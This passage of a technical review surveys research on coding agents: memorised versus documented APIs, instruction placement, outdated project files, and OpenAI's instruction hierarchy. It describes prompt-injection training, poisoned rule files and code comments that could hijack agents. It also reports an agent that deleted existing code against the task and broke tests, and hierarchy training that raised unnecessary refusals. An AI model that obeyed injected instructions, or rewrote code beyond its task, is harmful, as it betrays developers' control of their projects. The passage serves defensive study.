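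Wrong arguments accounted for 26.6% of the 781 programs that failed to run, and wrong assumptions about the function's behavior for 16%. In another example, a program from GPT-4o mini passed SciPy's new integration function a rule named "genz-malek", apparently a misspelling of the Genz–Malik rule. In 47.9% of cases, the error was unrelated to the API change.

These categories weaken the paper's conclusion that models struggle to override outdated knowledge. About 56 of the 2,970 programs, or 2%, used the old API, alone or together with the new one. Some of the omissions and wrong arguments surely also come from memory, but many of the remaining failures look like ordinary mistakes by small models.

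### Invented deprecations

Bae and colleagues avoided unverified conflicts by creating each conflict from the model's own answers. They gave Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters short Python problems from extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another set of basic exercises. They extracted the functions and operators each model used, then repeated the request with a statement that one of these no longer worked. In a variant, the statement also named a replacement with identical behavior.

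All three models mostly kept using the supposedly removed item. The table gives the share of answers that did so and, in the replacement variant, also did not use the new function.

| Model size | Function removed | Function replaced | Operator removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 94.9% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| 3 billion | 84.4% | 75.8% | 91.9% |
| 8 billion | 82.6% | 52.2% | 89.4% |

Larger models relied less on memory in all three columns. The paper's summary says that models rely more on memory as they grow. That is true of its other experiment, in which the models answered questions about capital cities after reading a false answer. With the plainest wording, the 1-billion-parameter model accepted the false capital in 47.7% of cases and the 8-billion-parameter model in 0.5%. The summary extends this result to code, although the section on code correctly reports that the larger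 models followed the context more often.

The difference may arise because a model only has to copy a word from the prompt to accept a false capital, but has to find another solution to write a program without a familiar function. Larger models are better at finding one. They may also be better at following instructions in general, and telling a model that a function can no longer be called is much like telling it not to use that function.

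Bae and colleagues conclude that naming a replacement may do harm. When the 8-billion-parameter model followed a statement that only removed a function, its code was correct in most cases. When the statement also named a replacement, a much smaller share of the code that followed it was correct. Correct code that followed the context made up 14.1% of all answers in both variants, so naming a replacement caused more attempts to comply but no more successful ones. In another 13.8% of answers, the model used both the old function and the new one, and all of these failed because the test made the old function raise an error.

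The statements in this experiment were also false and often absurd. Python's developers are very unlikely to remove a basic arithmetic operator, and the experiment cannot distinguish a model that sensibly rejects such a claim from one that is unable to comply with it. A genuine documentation page, with a version number and examples, would be more believable.

### Detecting and steering a conflict inside the model

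Bae and colleagues also investigated whether a conflict leaves a trace in the model's internal activity. As a model processes text, it passes a long list of numbers from layer to layer, called the residual stream. The researchers recorded this list at the first token of the answer and trained a linear probe on it. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

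P(y | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the recorded list, w and b are what the probe learns, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The two classes are reliance on memory and reliance on the context.

Probes trained and tested on code reached 100% accuracy in many layers of all three models. But the code data consisted of only 234 conflicting statements and 234 true ones, so a probe could probably do well just by picking up on the typical wording of a deprecation notice.

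In a harder test, the researchers applied a probe trained on the questions about capitals and Olympic winners to code. In most layers it did no better than guessing. The highest accuracy, 80.65%, came from layer 20 of the 8-billion-parameter model. The layers on either side reached 63% and 73%, and two layers further up accuracy fell back to 50%. In one layer of the 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was only 28%, so the signal there was reversed. The neighboring layers' scores make it unlikely that the peak is pure chance, but the researchers picked the best of 32 layers by its score on the test data, which inflates the figure. A tool that warned developers about conflicts would have to choose its layer in advance.

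The researchers then tried to change the model's choice with activation steering. They calculated the average difference between the model's activations on prompts with and without a conflict and kept only the component along the probe's direction. During generation, they added that component to the residual stream to push the model toward its memory or subtracted it to push the model toward the context. They counted an attempt as successful if the model's answer changed to the one from the desired source.

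The abstract reports an improvement of up to 12.6% over a random baseline. But the table of results contains no baseline, and it lists 0.126 as the plain success rate for the 8-billion-parameter model when a probe trained on questions is applied to code. In that setting, steering toward memory worked in 25% of cases, while steering toward the context, which a developer with up-to-date documentation would want, worked in 9.2%. Steering also requires access to the model's internal activations, which developers don't have when they use a commercial model through a web service.

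### Correcting the memory or the output

Another option is to change the model's weights so that the conflict disappears. Lin and colleagues tested ten such model editing methods on three code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, using EDAPIBench, a benchmark they built with more than 70 deprecated APIs. Starting from 145 pairs of old and new APIs, they found 65,596 real functions on GitHub that call the new version and cut each one off just before the call to make a prompt. They kept a prompt for a given model only if the model completed it with the deprecated API in all three attempts. This filter meets Bae and colleagues' definition because it establishes what the model writes from memory before any editing.

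The best existing method, AdaLoRA, taught the models the new APIs but also altered their answers to unrelated prompts. Lin and colleagues reduced these side effects by restricting the edits to layers specific to the API being updated. An edited model no longer needs the documentation for those APIs, but someone has to repeat the editing after each batch of library changes, and a project that still uses the old version would get the wrong code.

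The harness can also repair the output. Wang and colleagues, whose study supplied the 145 pairs, proposed a program that scans the model's completion for deprecated functions. When it finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, inserts the new function's name and has the model continue from there. This guarantees the right name but not the right arguments. Lin and colleagues point out that an editor waiting for such a scan cannot display the completion word by word.

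### Version-specific code from newer models

Developers often need code for an older version of a library because their project depends on it. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested models on 328 Python problems that each name a library version, and ran the models' code against hidden tests. A typical problem requires a violin plot in a version of the plotting library Seaborn that had replaced one of the violin plot function's arguments with two new ones, but GPT-4o mini used the old argument.

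The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models had been trained on them. The difficulty is picking the right version from several learned ones. The best commercial models of the time, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 48% to 51% of the problems.

The researchers then added a search step that placed three documentation pages in the prompt. GPT-4.1 improved from 48.5% to 58.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 48.8% to 56.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50.0% to 56.7%. Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest score with documentation, 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant pages, and without the right page a model could do little but rely on memory, so the failures in the remaining 40% of cases do not show that the models disregarded documentation.

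Error messages helped more than documentation. When a solution failed, the researchers ran a separate visible test and showed the model the resulting error. This raised GPT-4.1's score to 63.4% and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini's from 44.2% to 68.0%. Unlike the checklist in Ashik and colleagues' study, an error message contains information the model did not already have. Agents that could search the web also generally did better if they could run code. With one of the search tools, for example, running code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 41.7% to 55.3%. The comparison slightly favors error messages, since the visible test also revealed part of what the hidden tests would check.

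Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on *LibEvoBench*, which covers 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. In the main task, the model must fill in a missing function call in code from a real project. The researchers first provided only the code, then added a description of the function with its name removed, and finally added the required library version.

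The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 percentage points, but the version number made no measurable difference. On PyTorch functions that had changed between versions, GPT-5.5 was right 89.0% of the time without the version number and 90.4% with it, which is within the margin of error. The prompt evidently has to state what is different about a version, because the models can't reliably recall this from the number alone.

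Newer models still know much more about changed APIs than older models do. GPT-4.1 scored 61.3% on the same PyTorch functions without the version number. Across all tasks and libraries, GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% on unchanged functions and 86.1% on changed ones. Scores rose when the researchers let three models reason at length before answering the PyTorch questions, but the gap between unchanged and changed functions still widened for more recent releases.

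The gain from the description only partly supports the paper's claim that models benefit from documentation, because the description identifies the function the programmer wanted and usually does not contradict what the model has learned. The benchmark measures how well models remember different versions without testing whether they accept a correction.

Cipollone and colleagues also point out that an agent looks something up when it notices a gap in its knowledge, but a model that does not know an API has changed will not notice one. It writes the version it remembers, which may even run. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026), a study of what coding agents read and write, adds to this concern. It found that agents mostly opened instruction files they had been told to follow and notes they had written themselves. Most experiments on documentation place reference pages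 in the prompt, so they do not test whether an agent would look them up.

Current agents seem to trust supplied text too much, at least when it comes from project files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, report that agents using Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol followed an outdated instruction file over the project's actual code in 90.1% of choices. *Codified Context* (2026) describes an agent that relied on an old specification and connected a game's damage calculations to code the project had already replaced. In both cases, however, one supplied text conflicted with another, so we can infer little from these results about how the same models treat documentation that contradicts what they already know.

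*SWE-Chain* (2026) comes closer to everyday work. It tests eight frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on upgrading software packages from one release to the next according to a written specification. But an upgrade can fail for many reasons besides reliance on memory. None of these studies first records what a 2026 frontier model writes from memory and then gives it a full documentation page that contradicts it. The closest test, by Ashik and colleagues, used models whose training data ended in 2023, and their failure rates are probably higher than those of current models.

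The studies also don't examine the message role in which documentation arrives. Ashik and colleagues put the page in the same prompt as the request, but a coding assistant that looks up a page usually receives it as tool output, which models are trained to give the least authority. That training concerns instructions, whereas a statement about a function's arguments is information. A deprecation notice is both, since it reports a change and tells the programmer what to use instead.

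## Where an instruction is placed and how far it is obeyed

A rule can reach the model from several places. In the timeout example, the rule against new dependencies is in AGENTS.md, but it could also be in the system prompt or the developer's own request. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) calls these places instruction surfaces and distinguishes six. One is the harness's built-in text, which users usually cannot edit. The table lists the other five, with an invented example of how the rule might read in each.

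| Place | Usual author | Possible wording |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Developer of the application | Never add a dependency to a customer's project. |
| Project instruction file | Project maintainers | Dependencies: do not add any. |
| User message | Person making the request | Add the timeout without installing anything. |
| Tool description | Author of the tool | Install only packages that the project already lists. |
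| Skill description | Author of the skill | When changing network code, keep to the existing packages. |

Some rules fit only in certain places. For example, a rule about branch names could be in a project file or a system prompt, but it would make no sense in a tool's schema.

The place where an instruction is written, such as a project file or a tool description, is distinct from the role of the message that carries it. A project file can arrive in a user message, and a tool description in a developer message. Moving a rule from one place to another tends to change its role, position and wording at once, so it is hard to tell which change affected the model.

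### Rules that go against a model's defaults

An agent that always runs the tests before finishing will comply with a rule to run them, even if it ignores the rule. Huang and colleagues therefore report a separate score for against-prior rules, which require something models would not do by default. To identify these rules, they ran tasks without the rule on nine specific model versions and recorded whether the agents complied anyway. A rule received a label if at least five of the nine versions gave the same result. This method labelled 287 of the 642 rules in their library, and for the others they relied on earlier annotations, some of unknown origin. In total, they labelled 282 rules as against-prior, 115 as matching the default and 245 as neutral.

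The two scores are

accuracy = rules followed / rules judged

against-prior accuracy = against-prior rules followed / against-prior rules judged

Both measures leave out rules that a task gave the agent no chance to follow or break. Against-prior accuracy is the better measure of steerability, which is how reliably legitimate instructions change a model's output. A model that ignored every instruction could still have respectable accuracy because some rules match its habits, but it would fail most against-prior rules. Against-prior accuracy doesn't fully separate obedience from habit, because the labels describe what most of the nine builds did, and another model may have different habits.

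The main test has 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages and 25 to 35 rules spread over the five places. Twelve models attempted each task three times, and 256 different rules received at least one verdict. Accuracy ranged from 72.1% to 85.9%, and against-prior accuracy from 66.1% to 78.6%. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Against-prior accuracy | Difference in points |
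|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% | 7.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% | 7.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% | 3.6 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% | 7.4 |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% | 5.9 |

All 12 models were less accurate on against-prior rules, which oppose the usual default, than on all rules combined, by 5.8 points on average. Against-prior rules make up about 52% of the verdicts behind the overall accuracy, so the average gap is larger, about 12 points, when they are compared with the remaining rules alone. Claude Opus 4.7 followed roughly 79% of the against-prior rules and 94% of the others.

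Most of the failures (77%) were omissions, where the agent did not do something a rule required. But most of the rules required an action, and agents broke these only slightly more often (23.8%) than rules that forbade something or set an upper limit (20.8%). Of the six families of rules, those about the agent's output were the hardest (70.9% accuracy) and numerical limits were the easiest (82.6%).

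The percentages depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.2 took part in about 87% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample, the two judges agreed on only 62.1% of the 116 comparable verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.163. An earlier audit of a similar setup against human labels found 69% agreement. Scores for the same model and task also differed by 15.6 points on average between the best and worst of the three rounds, more than the 13.7 points between the first and last models in the ranking.

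The gap is better supported than the ranking. It also appears for all 12 models in the 5,013 verdicts that came from automatic checks alone, where it averages 13.1 points. That subset contains a different mix of rules, so the larger figure does not show that the judge's verdicts halved the measured gap. The researchers chose the 60 tasks from 80 candidates partly because those tasks separated the models in a pilot, so the scores may not be typical of everyday work.

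In the same data, accuracy ranged from 83.1% for rules in tool descriptions to 54.5% for rules in user messages, with system prompts at 73.6%. All the scored rules in user messages were against-prior, while the other places had a mixture, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that models follow user messages less closely. A fair comparison would need the same rules in each place.

### Many rules at once

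An agent that follows 86% of its rules will still break several in a long session. *OCTOBENCH* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent follows all of them. The benchmark has 217 tasks in 34 software environments and averages 33 yes-or-no checks per task. The checks cover system prompts, user messages, project files, skills, tool definitions, notes saved from earlier work and reminders that the harness inserts. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, worked in one of three harnesses (Claude Code, Kilo and Droid), and three other model instances served as judges.

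The models passed 79.8% to 85.6% of the checks but passed every check in only 9.7% to 28.1% of the tasks. If each check had an independent 85.6% chance of success, a model would pass all 33 less than 1% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model, did so 28.1% of the time, so its failures must cluster in certain tasks. A developer would see some sessions with no violations and others with many, and could infer little about the next session from a few clean ones.

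Ding and colleagues also report large differences between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.5 passed every check in 40.2% of tasks in Droid, 28.4% in Claude Code and 20.0% in Kilo. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 16.7% of tasks in Claude Code and in less than 8% in each of the other two. These comparisons are uncertain because the overall averages imply that about four fifths of the tasks ran in Claude Code. The scores for Droid and Kilo would then come from few tasks, which may also have been easier or harder than those in Claude Code.

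In another experiment, the researchers listed an agent's failed checks in the user message as explicit requirements and had it try again. The share of tasks with no violations rose by 7.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and by 16.8 for ChatGLM-4.6. Repeating a broken rule in the request evidently helps, but this does not show that user messages carry special weight, because the researchers also singled out a few rules from a long list and told the model it had broken them.

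### When two places disagree

In April 2026, Huang and colleagues ran a separate test of which instruction an agent follows when instructions in two places conflict. They used nine builds, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, most of them older than the models in the main test. Each run gave the agent a fixed task and two incompatible style rules, each in a different place. The researchers swapped the rules in half of the runs so that a model's preference for one rule would not favor either place. Automatic checks determined which rule the agent followed in 889 of the 916 runs.

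System prompts, project files and user messages tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22 each. Tool descriptions averaged 3.78 and skill descriptions 4.56. The researchers also fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. It gives each place i a strength s_i such that

P(i beats j) = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_i) + e^(s_j))

The strengths were 0.65 for project files, 0.60 for user messages, 0.57 for system prompts, −0.53 for tool descriptions and −1.29 for skill descriptions. These values imply that a rule in a project file beats one in a skill description about 87% of the time, one in a tool description about 76% of the time, and one in the system prompt about 52% of the time.

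The user message comes last but only ties for first, so the ranking does not fit the idea that the latest text wins. Role alone does not easily explain the ranking either. If a role gave equal authority to everything under it, tool descriptions should beat the user message in a template like harmony, where they share the developer message with the harness's own rules. The nine builds use different templates, however, and the pooled result does not show what happened under each. Tool descriptions likely rank low because models treat them as governing only the use of the tool, and a rule about coding style is out of place there.

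When the researchers resampled the builds and conflicts 10,000 times, 96.5% of the samples gave the same ranking. But only six of the nine builds showed the full ranking individually, and the researchers tested only four pairs of conflicting rules, all about style. A team using one particular model cannot assume that it follows the pooled ranking.

Ding and colleagues got a different result for project files. They built 32 tasks with one contradiction each and used a judge model to determine which instruction the agent had followed. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent followed the instruction from the place named first.

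| Conflict | Range over eight models | Average |
|---|---|---|
| User message against system prompt | 39.6% to 64.0% | 50% |
| System prompt against project file | 61.1% to 94.4% | 76% |
| User message against project file | 66.7% to 95.7% | 82% |

In both studies, models obeyed the user message and the system prompt about equally. In the 32 tasks, they obeyed both clearly more than the project file, while in the other test they obeyed all three about equally. The older models and small number of tasks may contribute to this difference, but the choice of rules may matter more. Ding and colleagues do not report swapping the two rules between places, so a model may have followed a rule because of its content rather than its source.

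The paper's breakdown of conflicts between user and system prompts suggests that obedience to the system prompt depends heavily on what it asks for. When the system prompt banned a Git command that discards commits and the user asked for it, six of the eight models always obeyed the ban. When the system prompt limited replies to 300 words and the user wanted detail, no model kept to the limit in more than 67% of cases, and two never did. Three models always obeyed a ban on emoji, and two never did. The Git ban was also worded more forcefully than the word limit, so the risk of losing commits may not be the only reason models obeyed it more often.

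Project files did not generally override the user's request in either study. A developer who wants an exception to a project rule therefore has a fair chance of getting it by stating it in the request.

### Length, position and contradictions in a project file

Project instruction files are now common. In *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, McMillan (2026) cites a survey that collected 2,303 of them from 1,925 repositories and an estimate that more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md. Advice on writing these files, such as keeping CLAUDE.md under about 300 lines, is also common but seldom comes with controlled evidence. Gloaguen and colleagues found that the files tended to lower agents' success on real Python tasks and raised costs by over 20%, but did not establish which features of the files were responsible.

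McMillan varied four features separately. The rule under test told the agent to begin every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit. Without an instruction file, the agent added this comment to none of 1,669 functions, so any compliance must come from the rule. The experiment ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions on two TypeScript projects and produced 16,050 observations of individual functions. Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller groups for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

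| Feature | Versions tested | Detectable effect on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25, 100, 250 and 500 lines | None, with evidence that there is none |
| Position of the rule | Five positions from top to bottom of a 250-line file | None, but inconclusive |
| Number of files | CLAUDE.md alone, with AGENTS.md, and with further files in subfolders | None, but inconclusive |
| Contradicting rule in AGENTS.md | Absent or present | None, with evidence that there is none |

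The distinction in the last column comes from Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For length and contradiction, the data were 10 to 20 times more probable if the feature had no effect than if it had one. For position and number of files, the test did not detect a difference. The main design had at least a 98% chance of detecting a 15-point shift in compliance, but only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of length.

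The range of lengths is also smaller than it looks. Captures by Paixão and colleagues showed that Claude Code adds tens of thousands of characters to every request, so even a 25-line file reaches the model in a long prompt. Adding the same comment every time is also about the easiest rule to follow, and a long file may do more harm to a rule that requires judgment.

The result for contradictions is surprising because Claude Code had loaded both files as project instructions, and the second explicitly prohibited such comments inside functions. One possible reason is that the rule under test was more specific and included a justification, while the opposing rule was general advice about clean code. Swapping the two rules between the files would have tested whether the outcome depended on their wording or on which one was in CLAUDE.md.

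Within a session, the odds of compliance fell by about 5.6% on average with each additional function the agent wrote. If an agent had a 90% chance of marking the first function, a steady decline at this rate would leave it about an 80% chance of marking the fifteenth. The actual decline was uneven, with much of it in the first three or four functions. It appeared in two of the three tasks with many functions, and McMillan had not predicted it but noticed it during the analysis. The task mattered more than any feature of the file. Compliance differed by 26.2 points between restructuring an existing sidebar and building a new analytics page, although both involved a similar number of functions.

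Ding and colleagues likewise found that most of their models followed fewer rules in sessions with more turns, though Claude Opus 4.5 was an exception. Long sessions often involve harder tasks, which could produce the same pattern. The comparison of functions within one session is less affected by this problem, but an agent may still leave the harder functions for later.

### When the project file is out of date

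These experiments assume that the project file is correct, but many files are never updated. Xu and Wu cite research by Denisov-Blanch and colleagues on 441 company repositories, where 73.8% of the configuration files for AI tools had no changes after the first commit. Treude and Baltes ran a checker on 356 public repositories, and in 23.0% of them it flagged instruction files that referred to code that no longer exists. An unchanged file can still be correct, but even active projects fall behind. After Supabase moved its dashboard to React 19, one of its skill files for agents still listed React 18 for 13 days.

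To measure the consequences, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file asked for another. The file might ask for progress messages through the print function, while every module used the logging library. Each project had a feature request that required four or five such choices but did not mention conventions. Each of the 16 kinds of choice appeared in both directions, so a model's general preference for logging, for instance, could not decide the result.

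Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent attempted each project twice unchanged and twice with one sentence added to the user's personal instruction file, for 320 runs in total. The added sentence was an instruction to follow the existing code where it conflicted with the documentation, and to report any conflict in the final reply.

| | Claude Code | Claude Code with the sentence | Codex | Codex with the sentence |
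|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choices that matched the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 of 80 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 100% | 100% | 78.8% | 100% |

In the runs without the sentence, 90.1% of choices followed the outdated file, as mentioned earlier, and 4.2% followed the code. When the sentence was included, 91.4% followed the code. Claude Code almost always reported the conflict, but treated the existing code as breaking the rules. Codex usually did not mention it. In a quarter of its runs, Codex changed the existing modules to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one project, it replaced a class with plain constants, so the tests could no longer import the class.

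The agents could not tell that the file was out of date. A file that asks for print when the code uses logging could be a leftover, or it could be a new policy that the team has not yet applied. If it is a new policy, following the file would be correct, and updating the old modules might be welcome. The 90.1% measures how strongly agents favor the file, and it is an error rate only because the researchers decided that the code was right. Breaking working tests is harder to defend in either case.

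The experiment also had no condition without an instruction file, so it is unclear how often the agents would have matched the existing code if nothing had contradicted it.

### Role, wording or position

Xu and Wu attribute the preference for the file to its message role. Both harnesses deliver the instruction file in a user message and the code as tool output, which developers train models to rank lowest to protect against prompt injection. Xu and Wu therefore predicted, correctly, that agents would follow the file even when they noticed the conflict, and that a sentence in the user's own instructions would reverse the outcome.

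But other explanations predict the same results. The file contains a direct command, whereas the code only provides examples, which do not show whether new code has to follow them. A model that favors explicit requests would follow the file whatever its role. The file also comes before the task and the code after it, so a preference for early text would have the same effect. The added sentence is itself an explicit command near the start of the prompt, so it would probably work under any of these explanations.

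Xu and Wu always changed role, wording and position together. Separating their effects would require delivering the same file as tool output, or putting examples of the existing code in the user message, and they did neither. Claude Code introduces project files with an emphatic statement that they override default behavior. Codex does not, yet it followed the file even more often, which rules out the explanation that the file was followed only because of that statement.

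They also cite the conflict test by Huang and colleagues, in which project files took precedence over tool descriptions, as a sign of the same ordering. This is weak support because a tool description is part of the configuration, not something a tool returned. The content of a rule evidently matters too. In their own results, Claude Code followed the file less than half of the time for choices about money and configuration, even though the file's role and position were the same as for every other choice.

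An earlier study, *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to holding the role constant. The researchers put ten coding rules in a workspace file, STYLE.md, and had existing code that contradicted either four or all ten of them. A script issued the tasks one at a time. In all 39 trials, which covered three models in one harness and a second harness, the agents followed the written standard on every contested point. To check that the agents were not simply writing sensible code, the researchers made the standard require the worse practice in some trials. The agents still followed it, for example by storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors.

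Coding harnesses normally load AGENTS.md automatically but not STYLE.md, and the tasks told agents to reread STYLE.md, so it probably reached the model as tool output, just like the code. If so, agents followed the written rule over the code even though both had the same role. That would count against role as the only explanation, but authority could still be a cause, because an agent told to consult a standard may reasonably treat it as part of the request. Mohammadi and colleagues leave open whether authority, the form of the text or the order of reading was responsible.

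Another comparison in the same study suggests that wording matters. The researchers counted how often agents chose the better of two practices when the existing code used it throughout.

| Written standard | Choices that followed the better practice |
|---|---|
| Agreed with the code | 100% |
| None | 33% |
| Demanded the worse practice | 0% |

The agents matched the code only a third of the time even when no standard competed with it, so the code's examples had limited influence on their own. The added sentence in the later experiment may have worked largely by turning those examples into an explicit requirement. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that deleting an outdated convention file is better than keeping it. The figures support this conclusion for the contested rules, but a real file also contains build commands and other rules that may still be correct.

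### What the added sentence could cost

The sentence gives existing code priority over any documentation that conflicts with it, even when the documentation is right. Suppose AGENTS.md requires parameterized database queries, which keep user input separate from commands, but older modules still assemble queries from strings. An agent that obeys the sentence would copy the older modules, and the new code may be open to attack. Teams often document a new convention before they convert the old code, and in that period the sentence would lead the agent to follow the old one. Xu and Wu tested only projects in which the file was supposed to be the outdated source, so their results do not show how often this would happen.

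The sentence may also give more authority to text inside the repository. It refers to conventions, which a careful model would distinguish from instructions in comments, but source files contain both. If every module begins with a comment telling programmers to register new functions with an outside service, an agent could treat this as a convention of the existing code. Anyone able to add code to the repository could then override the project file. Giving the project file priority is also risky, because an attacker can poison a rule file.

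Xu and Wu did not measure this risk, and neither did the other experiments on placement described here. The 40 projects contained no hostile text, and the tests checked only whether the software worked. A direct test could plant a harmless command in a code comment in the same projects and compare how often agents carry it out with and without the sentence. The test could also try a narrower sentence that names the conventions it covers, such as logging and error handling, and excludes comments. The result would matter most if harness makers put the rule in the system prompt, as the researchers suggested, because the rule would then apply to every user, including those whose repositories contain code from strangers.

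## How models learn to tell instructions from data

Models learn during training to rank a developer message above a web page; the chat template does not enforce this ranking, which is called the instruction hierarchy. They learn it partly from ordinary chat data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026), a paper on privileges in harnesses, notes that this data is mostly conversations with role markers in which the assistant nearly always follows the system prompt. A model trained on these conversations would learn to give system text more weight even if nobody had planned it. Developers then add examples written to teach the hierarchy, in which a request under one role conflicts with a rule under another.

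### Examples in which roles disagree

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) introduced this training at OpenAI in *The Instruction Hierarchy*. They compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. Their ranking puts system messages first, user messages second and tool outputs last. The model should follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the higher-ranked ones, which they call "aligned". It should ignore a "misaligned" one, or refuse if it can't proceed. Instructions that are merely unrelated also count as misaligned. For example, a chatbot set up to sell cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but it should not explain the equations of fluid flow.

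For aligned instructions, the researchers had a model write requests with several parts, such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish." They split each request, put the parts under different roles, and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For misaligned instructions, they usually trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked text.

To make a training example of indirect prompt injection, the researchers start with a recorded case in which a model searches the web and answers a question well. A second model, trained by trial and error to confuse the first, inserts an instruction into the search results. The first model then trains on the contaminated results paired with the original answer. In the timeout example, this would mean pairing a tampered documentation page with the code that a model wrote from the clean page.

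Tasks such as translation needed another method, because the text to translate was itself the injection. Wallace and colleagues added a system message that told the model to treat any instructions in the text as part of the text. They discarded the answers in which the injection still worked, then trained the model on the rest without the added message, so that it learned to treat such instructions as text without being told to.

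They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo this way and compared it with a version that had similar fine-tuning but no hierarchy examples. Robustness improved by up to 63% in the main tests. To test whether the model had learned a general rule, they left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's safety training) and injections through tools other than browsing. Robustness to these improved by up to 34%.

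The trained model still followed most harmless lower-ranked instructions, but it did worse on two test sets designed to provoke unnecessary refusals. One consisted of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks. The drop suggests the model had partly learned to react to wording.

For coding assistants, the biggest problem is that Wallace and colleagues simplified the data by treating every instruction in a web page or tool result as misaligned, although their own definition allows for aligned ones. A model that had fully learned this could not follow a README's setup steps when a developer asked it to. Wallace and colleagues list this simplification as something to refine.

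### The ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The first version, from 2024, gave the platform (OpenAI itself) the most authority, followed by developers, users and tools, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary that quotes it. By default, the model was to treat instructions as information if they appeared in tool outputs or in quoted text in any message, which included JSON, YAML and XML. Read literally, this would make a prompt's authority depend partly on its layout. If a harness wrapped AGENTS.md in XML tags inside a user message, the file would count as information unless something else in the prompt gave it authority.

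Later versions have more levels. The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) distinguishes root-level rules from user-level and guideline-level defaults. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a page from the University of California, San Francisco, links to the December edition and gives the order as root, system, developer and user. The table combines these with OpenAI's explanation of the levels and a commentary on the February 2025 edition.

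| Level | What it contains | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root and system | Hard rules, mostly prohibitions | Neither developers nor users |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds the application | Higher levels only |
| User | The user's instructions, and some of OpenAI's defaults | Higher levels; users can also change the defaults |
| Guideline | Weaker defaults | Developers and users |
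| Untrusted data | Tool output and quoted text | Carries no authority by default |

OpenAI ranks its own policies as well as messages. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the request outranks a default policy against abuse, but it should refuse a user who asks for help making a bomb.

Within a level, explicit instructions override implicit ones and later ones override earlier ones, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentary on the February edition. In the worked example, the project rules and the developer's request both have the user role, and the request comes second, so a developer who explicitly asked for a new dependency should get it. This fits the tests by Ding and colleagues, in which models usually followed the user message over the project file, although most were not OpenAI's models.

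### Conflicts that a program can grade

OpenAI's more recent training data covers four roles. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, published in March, rank them as system, developer, user and tool. They also state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of the i-th role, counting down from the system. Then

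Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if at least one reply is in both sets

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

A lower role can narrow the set of allowed replies but cannot restore any that a higher role has ruled out. In the worked example, the user-role messages allow only changes that add a timeout without a new dependency. The documentation page advises passing a timeout on every call and installing a companion package. No reply can satisfy both the user-role messages and the whole page, so the formula, taken literally, discards the page's good advice about timeouts along with its bad advice to install the package. Applying the formula to one instruction at a time makes more sense.

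The formula also misses some injections against coding agents, because an injection can ask for something extra without contradicting a higher-ranked message. Suppose the page asked the model to send a project file to an outside address. A reply could add the timeout and send the file, so the formula allows the instruction unless a higher-ranked message forbids it. Wallace and colleagues would count the instruction as misaligned because it has nothing to do with the request. This problem does not arise in Guo and colleagues' conflict tasks, where the lower-ranked text directly contradicts a higher-ranked rule.

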